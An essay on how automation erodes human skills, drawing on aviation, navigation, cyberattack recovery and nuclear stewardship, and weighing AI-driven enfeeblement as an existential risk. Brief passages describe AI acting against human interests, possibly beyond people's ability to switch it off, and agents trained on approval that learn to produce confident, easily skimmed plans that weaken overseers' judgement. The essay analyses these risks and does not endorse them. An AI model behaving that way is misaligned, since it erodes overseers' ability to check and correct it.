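Many organisations expect people to take over when their automation fails. This works only if someone knows how to do the job and has practised recently, the equipment still allows manual control, and people find out in time that something is wrong. Suppose software opens and closes a water company's valves. People can't take over if the engineers who knew the network have retired, or if the company has fitted valves that nobody can turn by hand. Engineers who last worked the valves ten years ago may be too slow. If a faulty sensor keeps showing normal pressure, they won't know they need to step in. The company must meet all of these conditions, so better training can't make up for valves that lack manual controls.

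Researchers have studied manual backup skills longest in airline flying. Pilots take off by hand and usually land by hand, but software does most of the flying in between. Pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for an average of less than five minutes per flight, according to *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from RASG-PA, an aviation safety group for the Americas.

### What pilots keep and what they forget

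Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in automated aircraft. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) switched off. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer, which normally keeps track of the route.

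On some flights the pilots steered by hand while the computer still tracked the route for them, and on others they had to navigate without the computer. The table shows the number of errors large enough to matter, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

| What the pilots had to do | What they did without | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on course during the arrival | Autopilot and flight director | 1 of 48 |
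| Keep to the assigned altitude | Autopilot and flight director | 5 of 48 |
| Keep to the assigned speed | Autopilot and flight director | 7 of 48 |
| Set the course for the final approach | Flight computer | 4 of 16 |
| Fly the right heading after abandoning the landing | Flight computer | 6 of 16 |
| Recognise the point at which to abandon the landing | Flight computer | 7 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation test without a serious error. Nearly all the others could still tune the radio equipment, so they had not forgotten the procedure. They made errors because they lost track of where they were and what had to happen next.

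Casner and colleagues also switched off the system that warns of instrument faults, without telling the pilots, and then introduced faults. When the altimeter was wrong, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five never checked the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 set off the stall warning, which signals that the wings are about to lose lift. Most then lowered the nose, but only five added power. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in training did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

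A similar failure had killed 228 people in June 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. One of the co-pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded repeatedly. The sensors recovered within about a minute, but the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude.

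The simulator study can't show that automation caused the pilots' weaknesses, because nobody had tested them earlier in their careers and there was no comparison group flying older aircraft. But pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow what the automation is doing may keep their skills. People who find it hard to concentrate may also be worse at these tasks anyway.

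Pilots' hand-flying skills may hold up less well than the study by Casner and colleagues suggests, because it counted only large errors and could have missed a smaller loss of precision. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a precise approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

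The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, later paid for a study of what pilots forget when they stop flying. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared eight pilots who met the rules on recent experience, eight who had been away for six to twelve months and eight away for one to two years. Each flew seven scenarios on a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eleven of those who had been away returned for a second test five months later.

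Pilots who had been away from work remembered the basic principles of flight and the local terrain, but had more trouble gathering information, combining it and making quick estimates. They also took five to eight seconds longer to act on a controller's request during the climb. They forgot the most about how the autopilot and flight computer worked, including which mode to use and where to find information. A pilot returning to work may therefore need to relearn the automation as much as flying by hand.

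Half of the 24 pilots entered the wrong instructions for a holding pattern (the loops an aircraft flies while it waits), with no difference between the groups, so time away did not explain this error. With only eight pilots in each group and two types of aircraft, the study could easily have missed moderate differences. It also did not compare pilots who used automation heavily with pilots who used it little, so it is only indirect evidence about automation's effects.

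### Why pilots rarely practise

IATA, the airlines' trade association, surveyed 5,650 pilots for its *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020). Of the 3,452 who answered a question about disengaging the autopilot, 37% said they had at some point been reluctant to do so. Their reasons included tiredness, bad weather, busy airspace, company rules and fear of punishment. Airlines monitor flight data, and some pilots worried that a small deviation while flying by hand would lead to a warning letter. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports the same fear in a survey of training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines.

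Training did not make up for this. Pilots typically got about half an hour of hand flying per training session. Of the 3,058 who said which phases of flight they practised by hand, 2,918 had practised approaches but only 542 had practised cruising, the phase in which the Air France crew lost control. Rules that require the autopilot at cruising altitude also prevent pilots from practising hand flying there on real flights.

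About two-thirds of the pilots rated their hand flying as good or very good. IATA notes that airlines' grading was lower, so pilots may not realise how much skill they have lost. The survey is better evidence of airline policies and pilots' attitudes than of flying skill. Pilots worried about the subject may also have been more likely to respond.

Simulators let pilots practise emergencies safely, and cheap ones may be good enough for practising some of the thinking involved. New European rules let airlines choose a suitable device for each training task, which may allow wider use of low-cost devices, according to AFM's *EASA introduces capability based FSTD qualification framework in 2026*. But mistakes in a simulator aren't dangerous, and pilots training in a simulator expect something to go wrong. Many pilots in the IATA survey thought they needed practice on real flights as well.

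### What the rules require

Regulators require some hand flying in training but mostly only recommend it on passenger flights.

| | Required | Only advised |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Hand-flown training exercises, including stalls, unreliable airspeed and engine failure on take-off | Regular hand flying on passenger flights, including whole departures and arrivals |
| Europe | Yearly proficiency checks, and training in preventing and recovering from loss of control | More hand flying in training and, where feasible, on passenger flights |

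In the United States, the FAA's circular *Flightpath Management* (2022), which has no legal force, recommends that pilots be able to fly the aircraft by hand at any time, even for an entire flight. It advises airlines against blanket bans on hand flying, and against quotas unless evidence supports them. Separate regulations, including a 2013 FAA rule that put more emphasis on manual handling and stall recovery, set the required exercises.

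The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, revised in June 2025, makes similar recommendations, none of them mandatory. But the agency is more cautious about extensive hand flying on normal flights, and wants airlines to assess the conditions carefully first. The disagreement is reasonable, since practising with passengers on board takes up the crew's attention to prepare them for a rare emergency.

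*Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) points out that the rules don't specifically require hand-flying practice between annual checks. Examiners tend to test it briefly, as part of a longer exercise, so a pilot can pass every check with little practice in between. The thinking that goes with hand flying seems to need the most frequent practice.

### Whether the lost skill outweighs the gain

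Automation has very probably made flying safer overall, even if pilots have lost some skill. EASA credits it with more precise flying, fewer opportunities for error and a lower workload. RASG-PA cites Airbus figures showing that each newer generation of airliners has had fewer fatal accidents per flight. Automation doesn't account for all of this improvement, because newer aircraft also have better engines and collision warnings, and training has improved.

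Hand flying matters most in accidents involving loss of control in flight. These accidents killed 949 people between 2012 and 2016, according to IATA figures that Leonidov cites, or about one in 18 million of the roughly 17 billion passengers airlines carried in those years. Better hand flying would have saved only some of those killed. Leonidov examined 73 such accidents and incidents from 2010 to 2024 and found that reports on 56% of them cited poor manual flying, slow recognition of the problem or wrong control inputs. That category is broad, and a pilot can make any of these mistakes without having lost a skill.

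Some evidence suggests that automated cockpits have not made everyday hand flying noticeably worse. In *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, Puentes studied voluntary reports of badly managed approaches flown by hand and found no significant difference between pilots of traditional aircraft and pilots of aircraft with advanced cockpits. However, pilots don't report every mistake, and the study did not cover sudden failures at high altitude.

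Puentes also wrote that pilots could regain up to 75% of their proficiency after as little as five minutes of practice. That is reassuring for a pilot returning from leave, who can practice in a simulator first, but the crew of Air France 447 had less than five minutes to regain control of the aircraft.

Airlines therefore have good reason to keep both automation and manual flying practice. Switching the autopilot off more often in good weather gives pilots some practice with little downside, and they can switch it back on if they get into difficulty.

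### Sextants on warships

The US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation in 1998 but began teaching the subject again in 2015 as a backup to satellite navigation, partly because an enemy could jam satellite signals or send false ones. In celestial navigation, a ship's officer works out her position by measuring the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant, noting the exact time and consulting an almanac. A practised navigator can get within a mile or two, whereas satellite navigation is accurate to a few metres.

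Celestial navigation was easy to bring back because sextants and almanacs were still available and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching people to use them. A sextant doesn't depend on satellites, so a crew can also use one to detect when their satellite position is badly wrong.

However, the academy brought back only a few hours of instruction, which is enough to understand the method but probably not enough to use it reliably on a rolling deck. Star sightings also require a clear sky and a visible horizon, and although they can replace satellites for finding a ship's position, they can't guide a missile. They give the Navy a useful backup for crossing an ocean, provided its officers keep practising at sea.

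### Running by hand after a cyberattack

On 23 December 2015, hackers took remote control of equipment at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within hours by travelling to the substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand. The companies still had breakers with manual controls and crews who knew how to use them.

The attackers had also wrecked some of the remote-control equipment. Two months later, the companies were still operating their networks under constraints, according to E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a study for the American electricity industry. The study rates the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and affected a small share of customers. Crews would have needed much longer to restart the whole country's network manually.

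The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro had to work by hand for longer. On 19 March 2019, ransomware, a program that locks files until the owner pays, disabled 500 of its servers and 2,700 of its computers, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*. The company shut down its entire network and refused to pay.

After the cyber attack on Norsk Hydro, employees took old manuals out of filing cabinets and worked with pen and paper. BTW Media's *Norsk Hydro manual recovery became part of the control record* relays Microsoft's account that former employees who knew the older processes came back to help. Hydro was also lucky that a sales manager in Belgium had printed his plant's entire order book hours before the company identified the attack, according to its *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber attack*.

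The fallback worked better in some parts of the company than in others. The Norwegian smelters kept running with more manual work, while some plants that shape aluminium into finished parts lost contact with their production systems and had to stop temporarily. Most factories did not depend directly on the central network for production, but Havtil's *Ransomware taught key lessons* explains that they could not continue for long without customer lists and orders. By 5 April, seventeen days after the attack, most operations were producing at or near normal levels, although Claims Journal (2019) reported that billing was still delayed. Rebuilding the computer systems took months.

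In both cases, people had worked without computers before or still had equipment designed for manual use. Hydro could telephone its retired staff for help in 2019, but they won't be available in 2040. If their successors have only ever used the software, the company will need to train some of them to work without it while somebody can still teach them.

### How far this carries over to AI

Some AI systems do far more work than the available people could take over. Suppose an insurer's AI decides 20,000 claims a day, and a trained person can decide 40. The insurer would need 500 people to replace it. If it has kept 50, they can decide 2,000 claims a day, and a ten-day outage would leave a backlog of 180,000. That may be acceptable if they have a quick way to find the most urgent tenth without the AI, such as claims from families left homeless by a fire, and can decide those first. Organizations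 that rely on AI at this scale need to agree before an outage which work their staff will do and which will wait.

Manual skills cannot replace an automated system that has to work faster than people can. A bank's fraud software approves or blocks a card payment in less than a second, and no number of clerks could do the same. If the software fails, the bank needs simpler software to fall back on, such as a rule that blocks large payments from abroad. People would still have to choose the rule, watch for problems and repair the main system. Keeping their skill at judging individual payments would help them do this.

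AI also tends to fail less obviously than an autopilot. The Air France crew knew at once that their autopilot had disconnected, whereas an AI that wrongly rejects a claim may give a fluent explanation. That is more like the faulty altimeter in the simulator, whose error pilots could detect only by checking another instrument. A second AI could check the first, but it may make the same mistakes if it was trained on similar data.

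Practice could provide a better check. If each of the insurer's 50 experts spent one day a month deciding claims without seeing the AI's answers, they would review about 2,000 of the month's 400,000 claims. If the AI's error rate rose from 2% to 4%, they would expect to find about 80 errors that month instead of 40, a difference too large to put down to chance. The experts would also make mistakes, so someone would have to settle their disagreements with the AI. But the insurer would use the same hours of work to keep its experts in practice and to monitor the AI.

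One day a month is about 5% of a person's working time. If each expert costs £60,000 a year, the practice costs the insurer about £150,000. Claimants need not get worse decisions, because the AI can check the experts' answers before anyone acts on them. Doctors could practise on scans in the same way, reading each one before they see what the software found. This kind of practice would be harder in colonoscopy, where a doctor who misses a growth may have to repeat the examination.

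Keeping the experts costs far more than giving them practice. If the insurer has no other work for any of the 50, it pays £3 million a year for people it needs only in an outage. Airlines pay extra only for the practice, because the law already requires pilots on every flight. The number required could fall, however. In *Europe Urges Automation, FAA Stresses Stick And Rudder*, AVweb reports that European regulators have asked for international standards that would allow airliners to fly with a single pilot.

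## Whether enfeeblement could be permanent, and whether people could rebuild

An insurer that keeps 50 experts can get through a ten-day outage. After enfeeblement, hardly any organisation would have such experts left to take over in an outage lasting years. Researchers call a danger existential if it could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The case for enfeeblement as an existential risk therefore depends on showing that people could never regain the lost skills.

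### The argument in four premises

The fullest version of the argument runs as follows:

1. AI takes over most of the work that keeps people alive and governs them, such as running farms, power grids, hospitals and ministries.
2. Human competence falls below what people would need to do this work themselves or to direct the AI that does it.
3. The AI then fails, or acts against human interests.
4. People can't recover before the damage becomes permanent.

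Hendrycks and his colleagues come close to this version in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* but leave out the third premise. They regard complete dependence on AI as a catastrophe even if the AI never breaks down, because humanity would already have lost effective control.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, are more concerned with lost influence than lost skill. The process they describe doesn't require an AI to malfunction or seek power. They argue that governments and companies serve people fairly well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as some oil-rich states do now. Skills decline too, because firms and workers stop investing in any skill they expect AI to take over. That makes AI more likely to take over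 the work, even if it can't do it yet.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, assumes that the AI acts in humanity's best interests. People follow its advice because their own decisions turn out worse, and they gradually lose the ability to decide for themselves. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints one person to manage another's affairs, and considers the loss of autonomy a harm that no benefit can make up for.

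These arguments lead to two different end states.

| | Collapse after AI fails | Lasting dependence while AI works |
|---|---|---|
| Daily life | Food, water and power run short | Possibly very comfortable |
| Premises required | All four | The first two, and some reason why people can't take back control |
| What would make it permanent | Survivors die out or never rebuild industry | Nobody has the skill, the power or the wish to change things |
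| When people would notice | Within days | Perhaps never |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts dependence on AI as permanent only if people have lost both their influence over civilisation's course and any realistic way of regaining it. A society that delegated a great deal of work to AI would not meet this test if people could still replace the AI or change its instructions. It could remain in that reversible state for a century and then become permanently dependent.

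### How well the first three premises hold up

The first premise is well supported as a trend in programming and office work, but much less so in the physical work of keeping a country supplied. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to spread the trend everywhere, since a company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that doesn't. Aviation is a counterexample so far. Airlines compete fiercely on cost, yet they still employ pilots to watch autopilots because the law requires it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to feel the same pressure from rival countries, which would be harder to resist because no higher authority can impose one rule on all of them.

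The evidence for the second premise comes from a few workplaces, and nobody has shown a loss of skill across a whole profession, let alone in every country at once. Perhaps one to two billion people live by subsistence farming, so the world is far from losing the ability to produce food. A worldwide loss is easier to imagine for a skill few people have, such as making advanced chips.

Directing work usually takes less skill than doing it, but people could lose the ability to direct it too. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could speed up this loss. Developers often train AI agents on signals of human approval. A tired overseer tends to approve plans that look confident and are easy to skim, so training rewards the agent for producing more of them, and the next overseer has even less information for judging the plans. The mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues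 have not measured it.

The third premise is mostly conjecture. AI services have short outages, but they have never all failed at once for a long period. One objection is that a country using many separate AI systems would be very unlikely to lose them all at once. Suppose it relies on four, each with a 1% chance per year of a year-long failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four start in the same year is one in 100 million.

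But suppose there is also a 0.1% chance per year of an event that stops all four systems, such as a war that destroys data centres or a hidden fault in chips they all use. The chance of losing all four is about one in a thousand per year, and adding a fifth system with the same chips would hardly reduce it. Having separate companies run the systems therefore provides less protection than giving them separate chips, power supplies and networks. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* argues more generally that some kinds of complexity make a civilisation fragile enough to create existential risk.

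A partial failure could also cause serious trouble if the remaining systems lacked the computing power to handle the extra work. But companies can keep copies of an AI model in many places. If the chips survived, engineers might only need to restore electricity and start a copy, which would be much quicker than teaching millions of people to manage without AI.

The alternative in the third premise, that AI acts against human interests, is different because people would have to overcome an opponent as well as rebuild. Even a highly skilled society might lose. Competence would help people notice what was happening and run essential services after switching the AI off, but it would not guarantee that they could switch it off.

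### The time available and the time needed

After a long failure, people can recover without disaster only if

S > R

where S is how long stores and damaged systems can meet basic needs, and R is how long people take to relearn the work and restore those systems.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the AI that runs a country's waterworks stops for good. Running them by hand takes 16,000 operators, and stocks of chemicals and spare parts will keep the water safe for 15 months. Each person who knows the job can train one newcomer in three months, so the number of operators doubles every three months.

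| Who is left | Time to double | Time to reach 16,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 specialists | 3 months | 12 months | 3 months to spare |
| 125 specialists | 3 months | 21 months | 6 months late |
| 125 specialists, with a tool that speeds up training | 2 months | 14 months | 1 month to spare |
| Nobody, so 125 people first spend a year learning from records | 3 months | 33 months | 18 months late |

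Losing seven-eighths of the specialists adds nine months, because replacing them takes only three more doublings. Losing the last 125 adds another year. A small group of practising experts is therefore much better than none, provided they can teach. Larger stocks of chemicals and parts also help. If they lasted two years, 125 specialists would be enough.

Starting with 125 specialists, the country would miss its deadline but still have some water. It would have 4,000 operators when its chemical stocks ran out, enough to run a quarter of the network if they could find more chemicals. Many people might die or have to leave, but the others could go on training. The collapse would be permanent only if their descendants also kept failing for generations, even with the old pipes and manuals still there. Recovering too late to prevent a disaster is much easier to imagine than never recovering.

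A real failure would be harder to handle than this example because the systems depend on one another. Waterworks need electricity, and trainee operators need food. If the grid's staff needed AI to restart the power, and the AI's data centres needed power to start, neither could be restarted first. Power companies already prepare for a similar problem by keeping some generators that can start without outside electricity, a procedure called a black start. A society that depended on AI could keep some computers and power stations ready in the same way.

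### What survivors would have to work with

Most research on recovery deals with nuclear war, pandemics or asteroids. Luisa Rodriguez, funded by the Forethought Foundation, asked whether a collapse of civilisation would lead directly to human extinction. She defines collapse as almost all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government stopping for more than six months.

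Rodriguez uses the science writer Lewis Dartnell's term "grace period" for the time when survivors can still live on what is left in shops and warehouses. She estimates that these supplies would last billions of people between several months and a year, but could last a much smaller population a decade or more. She calls the calculation very rough, and it assumes that people eat the food before it spoils.

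In her mildest case, half the world's population has died but the buildings and roads are intact. She doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, she expects people to compete violently for supplies, after which at least tens of millions would survive. A sudden failure of AI might do as little damage to buildings and roads, but everyone would be alive at first, so the same supplies would have to feed twice as many people. S would be shorter, but there would be more people to do the work.

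Survivors would also have to learn unfamiliar skills. Rodriguez discusses the Franklin expedition, whose 100-plus members died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. She then searched a popular survival handbook for the facts that would have saved Franklin's men and other lost explorers, and found almost all of those facts or close substitutes. That is encouraging, but she already knew what to look for, and a starving beginner would not. A beginner would also need to practice hunting seals, not just read about it.

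Her strongest argument against extinction is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' survival is independent, the chance that every group dies out is about one in 3,000. But if one shared cause determined whether they all died out, the chance would be 99%. Communities that could feed themselves without AI would therefore protect humanity from extinction even if most people could not feed themselves that way.

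Recovery requires more than avoiding extinction. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* points out that writers on recovery rarely define it, and proposes that a civilisation has recovered once it has technology advanced enough to make it collapse. If nuclear weapons count, the world had reached that level by the middle of the twentieth century, when it had power grids and antibiotics but no useful AI. Survivors could therefore recover without rebuilding AI.

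People who fell all the way back to hunting and gathering might need around 5,000 years to industrialise again, judging by how long the original transitions took. The philosopher Toby Ord is optimistic about their chances. He pointed out in *The Precipice* (2020) that civilisation had arisen independently at least seven times, and that survivors would find crops, farm animals and plenty of metal. They could melt down old railings, which is much easier than smelting iron from ore.

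Energy is a greater worry. Making steel, glass, cement and fertiliser takes intense heat, which now comes mostly from fossil fuels, and people have already burned much of the coal that was easiest to reach. *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (Dartnell, 2015) considered whether survivors could industrialise again. Dartnell's answer was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult", probably with a mixture of wood fuel and renewable energy (quoted in Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*). The philosopher William MacAskill was otherwise optimistic about recovery, but in 2022 he cited the essay and made an exception for a world that had used up its fossil fuels. Ord was less concerned, because abandoned mines would make the remaining coal easier to reach than coal was in the eighteenth century.

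A failure of AI would leave survivors with better energy supplies than a nuclear war would. Dams, wind turbines and mines would remain, and many would work for years. But turbines and solar panels wear out within a few decades, so people would have to learn to make replacements in that time or find another source of power. Population might also be less of a problem. Henrich's model implies that small groups struggle to keep difficult skills, but if most people survived, there would be plenty of people to learn those skills and too few to teach them.

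### Fewer specialists, and an AI on a laptop

Dartnell (2015) points out in *The Knowledge* that no one person understands much of the technology that supports a modern society. The knowledge is spread across millions of specialists, and recovery from a disaster depends on enough of them surviving to cover every essential field. AI could leave gaps in that coverage before any disaster happened. If a grid had failed in 1990, a country could have called on thousands of engineers who had run it with little help from software. By 2060 it might have very few such engineers, even if nobody had died.

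The usual answer is to store knowledge on paper. The Long Now Foundation, an American organisation that promotes long-term thinking, is building a library for this purpose, the Manual for Civilization. Long Now's *The Knowledge* (2014) describes Dartnell's book as one of the library's volumes. Books need no power and can last for centuries. But a book can't detect a reader's misunderstandings, and in an emergency a beginner would struggle to search a library that covered every industry.

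A stored AI model could do both. Some developers release models that anyone can download, and the smaller ones run on an ordinary laptop with no internet connection. One or two solar panels could power the laptop. Survivors could describe a broken pump, ask what to check first and get a design for a replacement using the materials they had. In the waterworks example, this kind of help could shorten training from three months to two. AI might therefore reduce the number of specialists but also make it easier to train replacements.

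Such an archive would have several weaknesses:

- Survivors could not make new chips, so it would last only as long as the existing computers, perhaps ten or twenty years. The memory in many laptops can also lose data if it goes without power for years.
- The model would sometimes be wrong. As with the reconstruction of old video games, it would be most useful where people could check the result. They could see at once whether a pump worked, but might learn that the water was unsafe only when people fell ill.
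- It would lack any tacit knowledge that never reached its training data.
- If the original disaster came from a fault in a widely used model, or from AI acting against people, a copy of the same model might not be safe to use.

Storing several models from different developers, some of them years old, would reduce the last danger. Survivors could deal with the first by having the AI print instructions while the computers still worked. Such an archive would be cheap, since it needs little more than a few sealed laptops, solar panels and printers in each region.

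There seem to be no trials of offline AI for this purpose, although one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask two groups of beginners to get a small waterworks working again, one group with manuals and the other with the same manuals and an offline model. The difference in how long they took to produce safe water would be a direct estimate of how much the AI shortened R.

Records and stored models weaken the fourth premise. Large societies have usually regained the important techniques they lost, with help from neighbours who had kept a related skill. But if every country came to rely on AI in the same way, there might be no such neighbours, and nobody knows how well records alone could replace their help. The claim that survivors could never rebuild is therefore conjecture, and the limited evidence counts against it.

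### Whether people would end a dependence that works

Many would expect people to correct a lasting dependence on AI before it became serious. People would face no deadline for doing so, and skills fade over years, so they would have time to notice. A society could revive a lapsed skill, as the US Navy did with celestial navigation, if somebody could still teach it.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would act in time. The economy might be growing quickly and public services improving, so people would see little sign of trouble. Companies that profited from AI could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Attempts to fix one problem could also make another worse. For example, if the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would be safe from poverty but would rely for their income on a government that no longer needed them.

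If AI rarely failed, people would also get little practice at recovering from failures. Archaeologists have found that ancient populations that suffered more frequent declines tended to recover from them faster. A society whose AI failed briefly every year might maintain its skills and stocks better than one whose AI had worked perfectly for fifty years.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a threshold beyond which reversal becomes practically impossible, even if people can see the danger. Nobody has shown that this threshold exists, or where it is. Kulveit and colleagues list finding such tipping points as an open research question, and they think people can still intervene. Their account of the pressures is plausible, but their claim that the loss would be "effectively irreversible" assumes that no large country would hold out or change course.

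Krook's main example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money and much of her life under a conservatorship from 2008 to 2021. Krook suggests that humanity might likewise need a long time to regain its skills. But Spears kept touring and performing during the conservatorship, so she had not lost her abilities. She lacked the legal power to make her own decisions, which a court eventually restored. Her case illustrates Kulveit and colleagues' concern about losing influence better than it does deskilling. It also shows why losing influence might be worse than losing skills, since humanity would have no outside court to restore it.

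Another difficulty with Krook's scenario is that, if autonomy matters as much as Krook believes, an AI that acted in people's best interests would help them keep it. Rousse discusses work by the writer Brian Christian and the psychologist Alison Gopnik on how good carers help others become independent, sometimes putting that ahead of what the person wants at the moment. An AI like that would teach people to manage without it. Krook's outcome therefore requires either an AI that puts people's comfort ahead of their independence or people who keep refusing to learn.

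People might well turn them down, because learning to run a power grid takes years and few would bother if the AI had never failed. Rousse's concern about care applies here too, since people who no longer felt responsible for the systems around them would have little reason to learn how they worked. They might also have forgotten how to organise a large project together, because AI agents would have been making requests, keeping promises and settling disputes for them.

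Even so, a society that depended on a working AI would have plenty of food, all its equipment and a patient teacher, which survivors of a collapse would lack. A few thousand volunteers could relearn a critical skill within years if the AI would teach them and the law allowed them to practise on real equipment. Whether the society remained permanently reliant on the AI would then depend more on who had the power to change the arrangement than on how much people had forgotten.

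## Which skills to keep in human hands and how to pay for them

A society can't keep every skill that AI takes over, because people who practise old skills have less time for other work. It is worth keeping a reserve of skilled people if

pH + B > C

Here p is the chance per year of a serious failure, and H is the harm the reserve would prevent if one happened. B is the yearly value of having these people catch AI mistakes while the system is working. C is the yearly cost of keeping them in practice, including the value of whatever else they would have done.

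H is greatest when people suffer badly without the skill, it takes beginners a long time to learn, and nothing else would meet the need. B is greatest when AI's mistakes do serious harm and only an expert would notice them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses similar criteria to decide how closely to supervise work given to AI, and calls for more oversight of tasks that have serious consequences, are hard to check or can't be undone.

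Nobody knows p for most AI systems, but some skills are easy to classify without it.

| | Restarting a power grid | Emergency surgery | Tax accounting | Map reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without it | Severe within days | Deaths within hours | Late or wrong tax bills | Usually a delay |
| Time to relearn | Years | Ten years or more | Months to a few years | Days |
| Another route | Power from neighbouring countries, if they have any | Another hospital, if it is close | Extended deadlines and estimated bills | Road signs, or asking someone |
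| Needed to check AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Cost of upkeep | Low, since few people need the skill | High, but mostly part of normal work | Moderate | Very low |
| What to keep | A dedicated team that holds regular drills | The skill in every emergency surgeon | A core of experts who check and teach | Nothing, except in jobs such as mountain rescue |

Grid operators in Spain and Portugal needed the first of these skills on 28 April 2025, when both countries lost almost all their power. They restored it within a day, using connections to France and Morocco and hydroelectric stations that could start without outside power. If the neighbouring grids had failed too, the operators would have had only the hydroelectric stations and the people who knew how to use them.

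Surgery needs a larger reserve of skilled people than tax accounting does, because a bleeding patient can't wait for an expert from another city. A government can postpone a tax deadline while accountants recover their skills, and the Finnish accountants who lost their software were recovering theirs within about two years.

### The case against preserving skills

C is easy to underestimate. Suppose software lets a radiologist read a scan in six minutes instead of ten. For every hour she practises without it, four fewer patients get their results. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that Britain already has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, so those patients would wait longer, even if the failure she is practising for never happens.

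Governments may also choose the wrong skills. Professions have a financial interest in exaggerating how much society needs their skills, since rules requiring humans to do the work protect their income. The money spent on maintaining a skill might also buy a better backup, such as a second AI system that runs on different chips.

These are good reasons not to keep whole professions in practice just in case, but they are weaker objections to keeping a small core of experts who can teach others quickly, as in the waterworks example. A second AI can take over during an outage, but someone still has to decide which system is right when the two disagree. Keeping experts in practice also costs less if that practice doubles as a check on the AI, as it would for the insurer whose staff decide some claims without seeing the AI's answers.

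### Weapons designers who can't test

American nuclear weapons designers have had to maintain their skill for over thirty years without the nuclear tests that used to teach it. *Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002), an anthropologist's study of designers at Los Alamos, describes how beginners learned by helping to design a device, build it and explode it under the Nevada desert, which could take from six months to five years. Testing stopped in 1992, so a designer who was 30 then is now about 64.

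The government replaced testing with a programme called stockpile stewardship. Scientists simulate explosions on supercomputers and compare the results with records of old tests. They also do experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) puts regular spending on the warhead stockpile at $20.4 billion for 2026. Of this, $3.3 billion covers research, design and certification. That is the closest available figure for the cost of maintaining expert judgement, though it also includes a great deal of equipment. For 2027 the NNSA asked for $4.6 billion for this work but nothing for its academic programmes, which had received $100 million. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) found that the agency had collected estimates of its scientific workforce needs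 for the next twenty years but had not fully assessed them.

Some critics want to resume nuclear testing. Mark Schneider argued in 2025 that stewardship was like putting aircraft into service without flying them first, and that a few tests would be cheaper and more informative. Miller replies in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025) that the United States never did enough tests to establish reliability statistically. Even during the Cold War, confidence in the weapons depended on experts' judgement of simulations, experiments and a limited number of test explosions. Simulations have since improved enough to explain some results that had puzzled designers for decades.

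George Miller used to direct the Livermore weapons laboratory, so he is defending a programme he helped to run. His answer is persuasive about the weapons, but it makes training new experts even more important. Scheber (2025) argues that inexperienced designers need more experimental work to develop their judgement. The laboratories could measure that judgement without a nuclear explosion by asking new designers to predict the results of old tests they have not seen.

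Congress has also made practice a legal duty. U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* sets up a programme to "continually exercise" the abilities needed to design and make nuclear weapons, and to pass direct experience on to the next generation. Designing new weapons is one way to do that. Williams (2026), the agency's head, told Congress that the agency would no longer be solely a scientific stewardship organisation. New designs would give designers more practice but could encourage an arms race, a risk that practice in surgery or accounting does not carry.

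Other professions could use old records in the same way. A hospital about to adopt diagnostic AI could save thousands of scans, along with its doctors' unaided readings and the patients' eventual diagnoses. Future doctors could practise on the scans and compare their readings with those of doctors who had learned without AI.

### Restarting plutonium pit production

The United States kept its warhead designers working but let the manufacture of plutonium pits, the cores of the warheads, almost stop. During the Cold War it could make more than a thousand pits a year, according to GAO. After the Rocky Flats plant stopped production in 1989, the country made no new pits for the stockpile until Los Alamos produced one in 2007. Los Alamos could make up to ten a year, but stopped in 2012 when it had made as many as the government needed.

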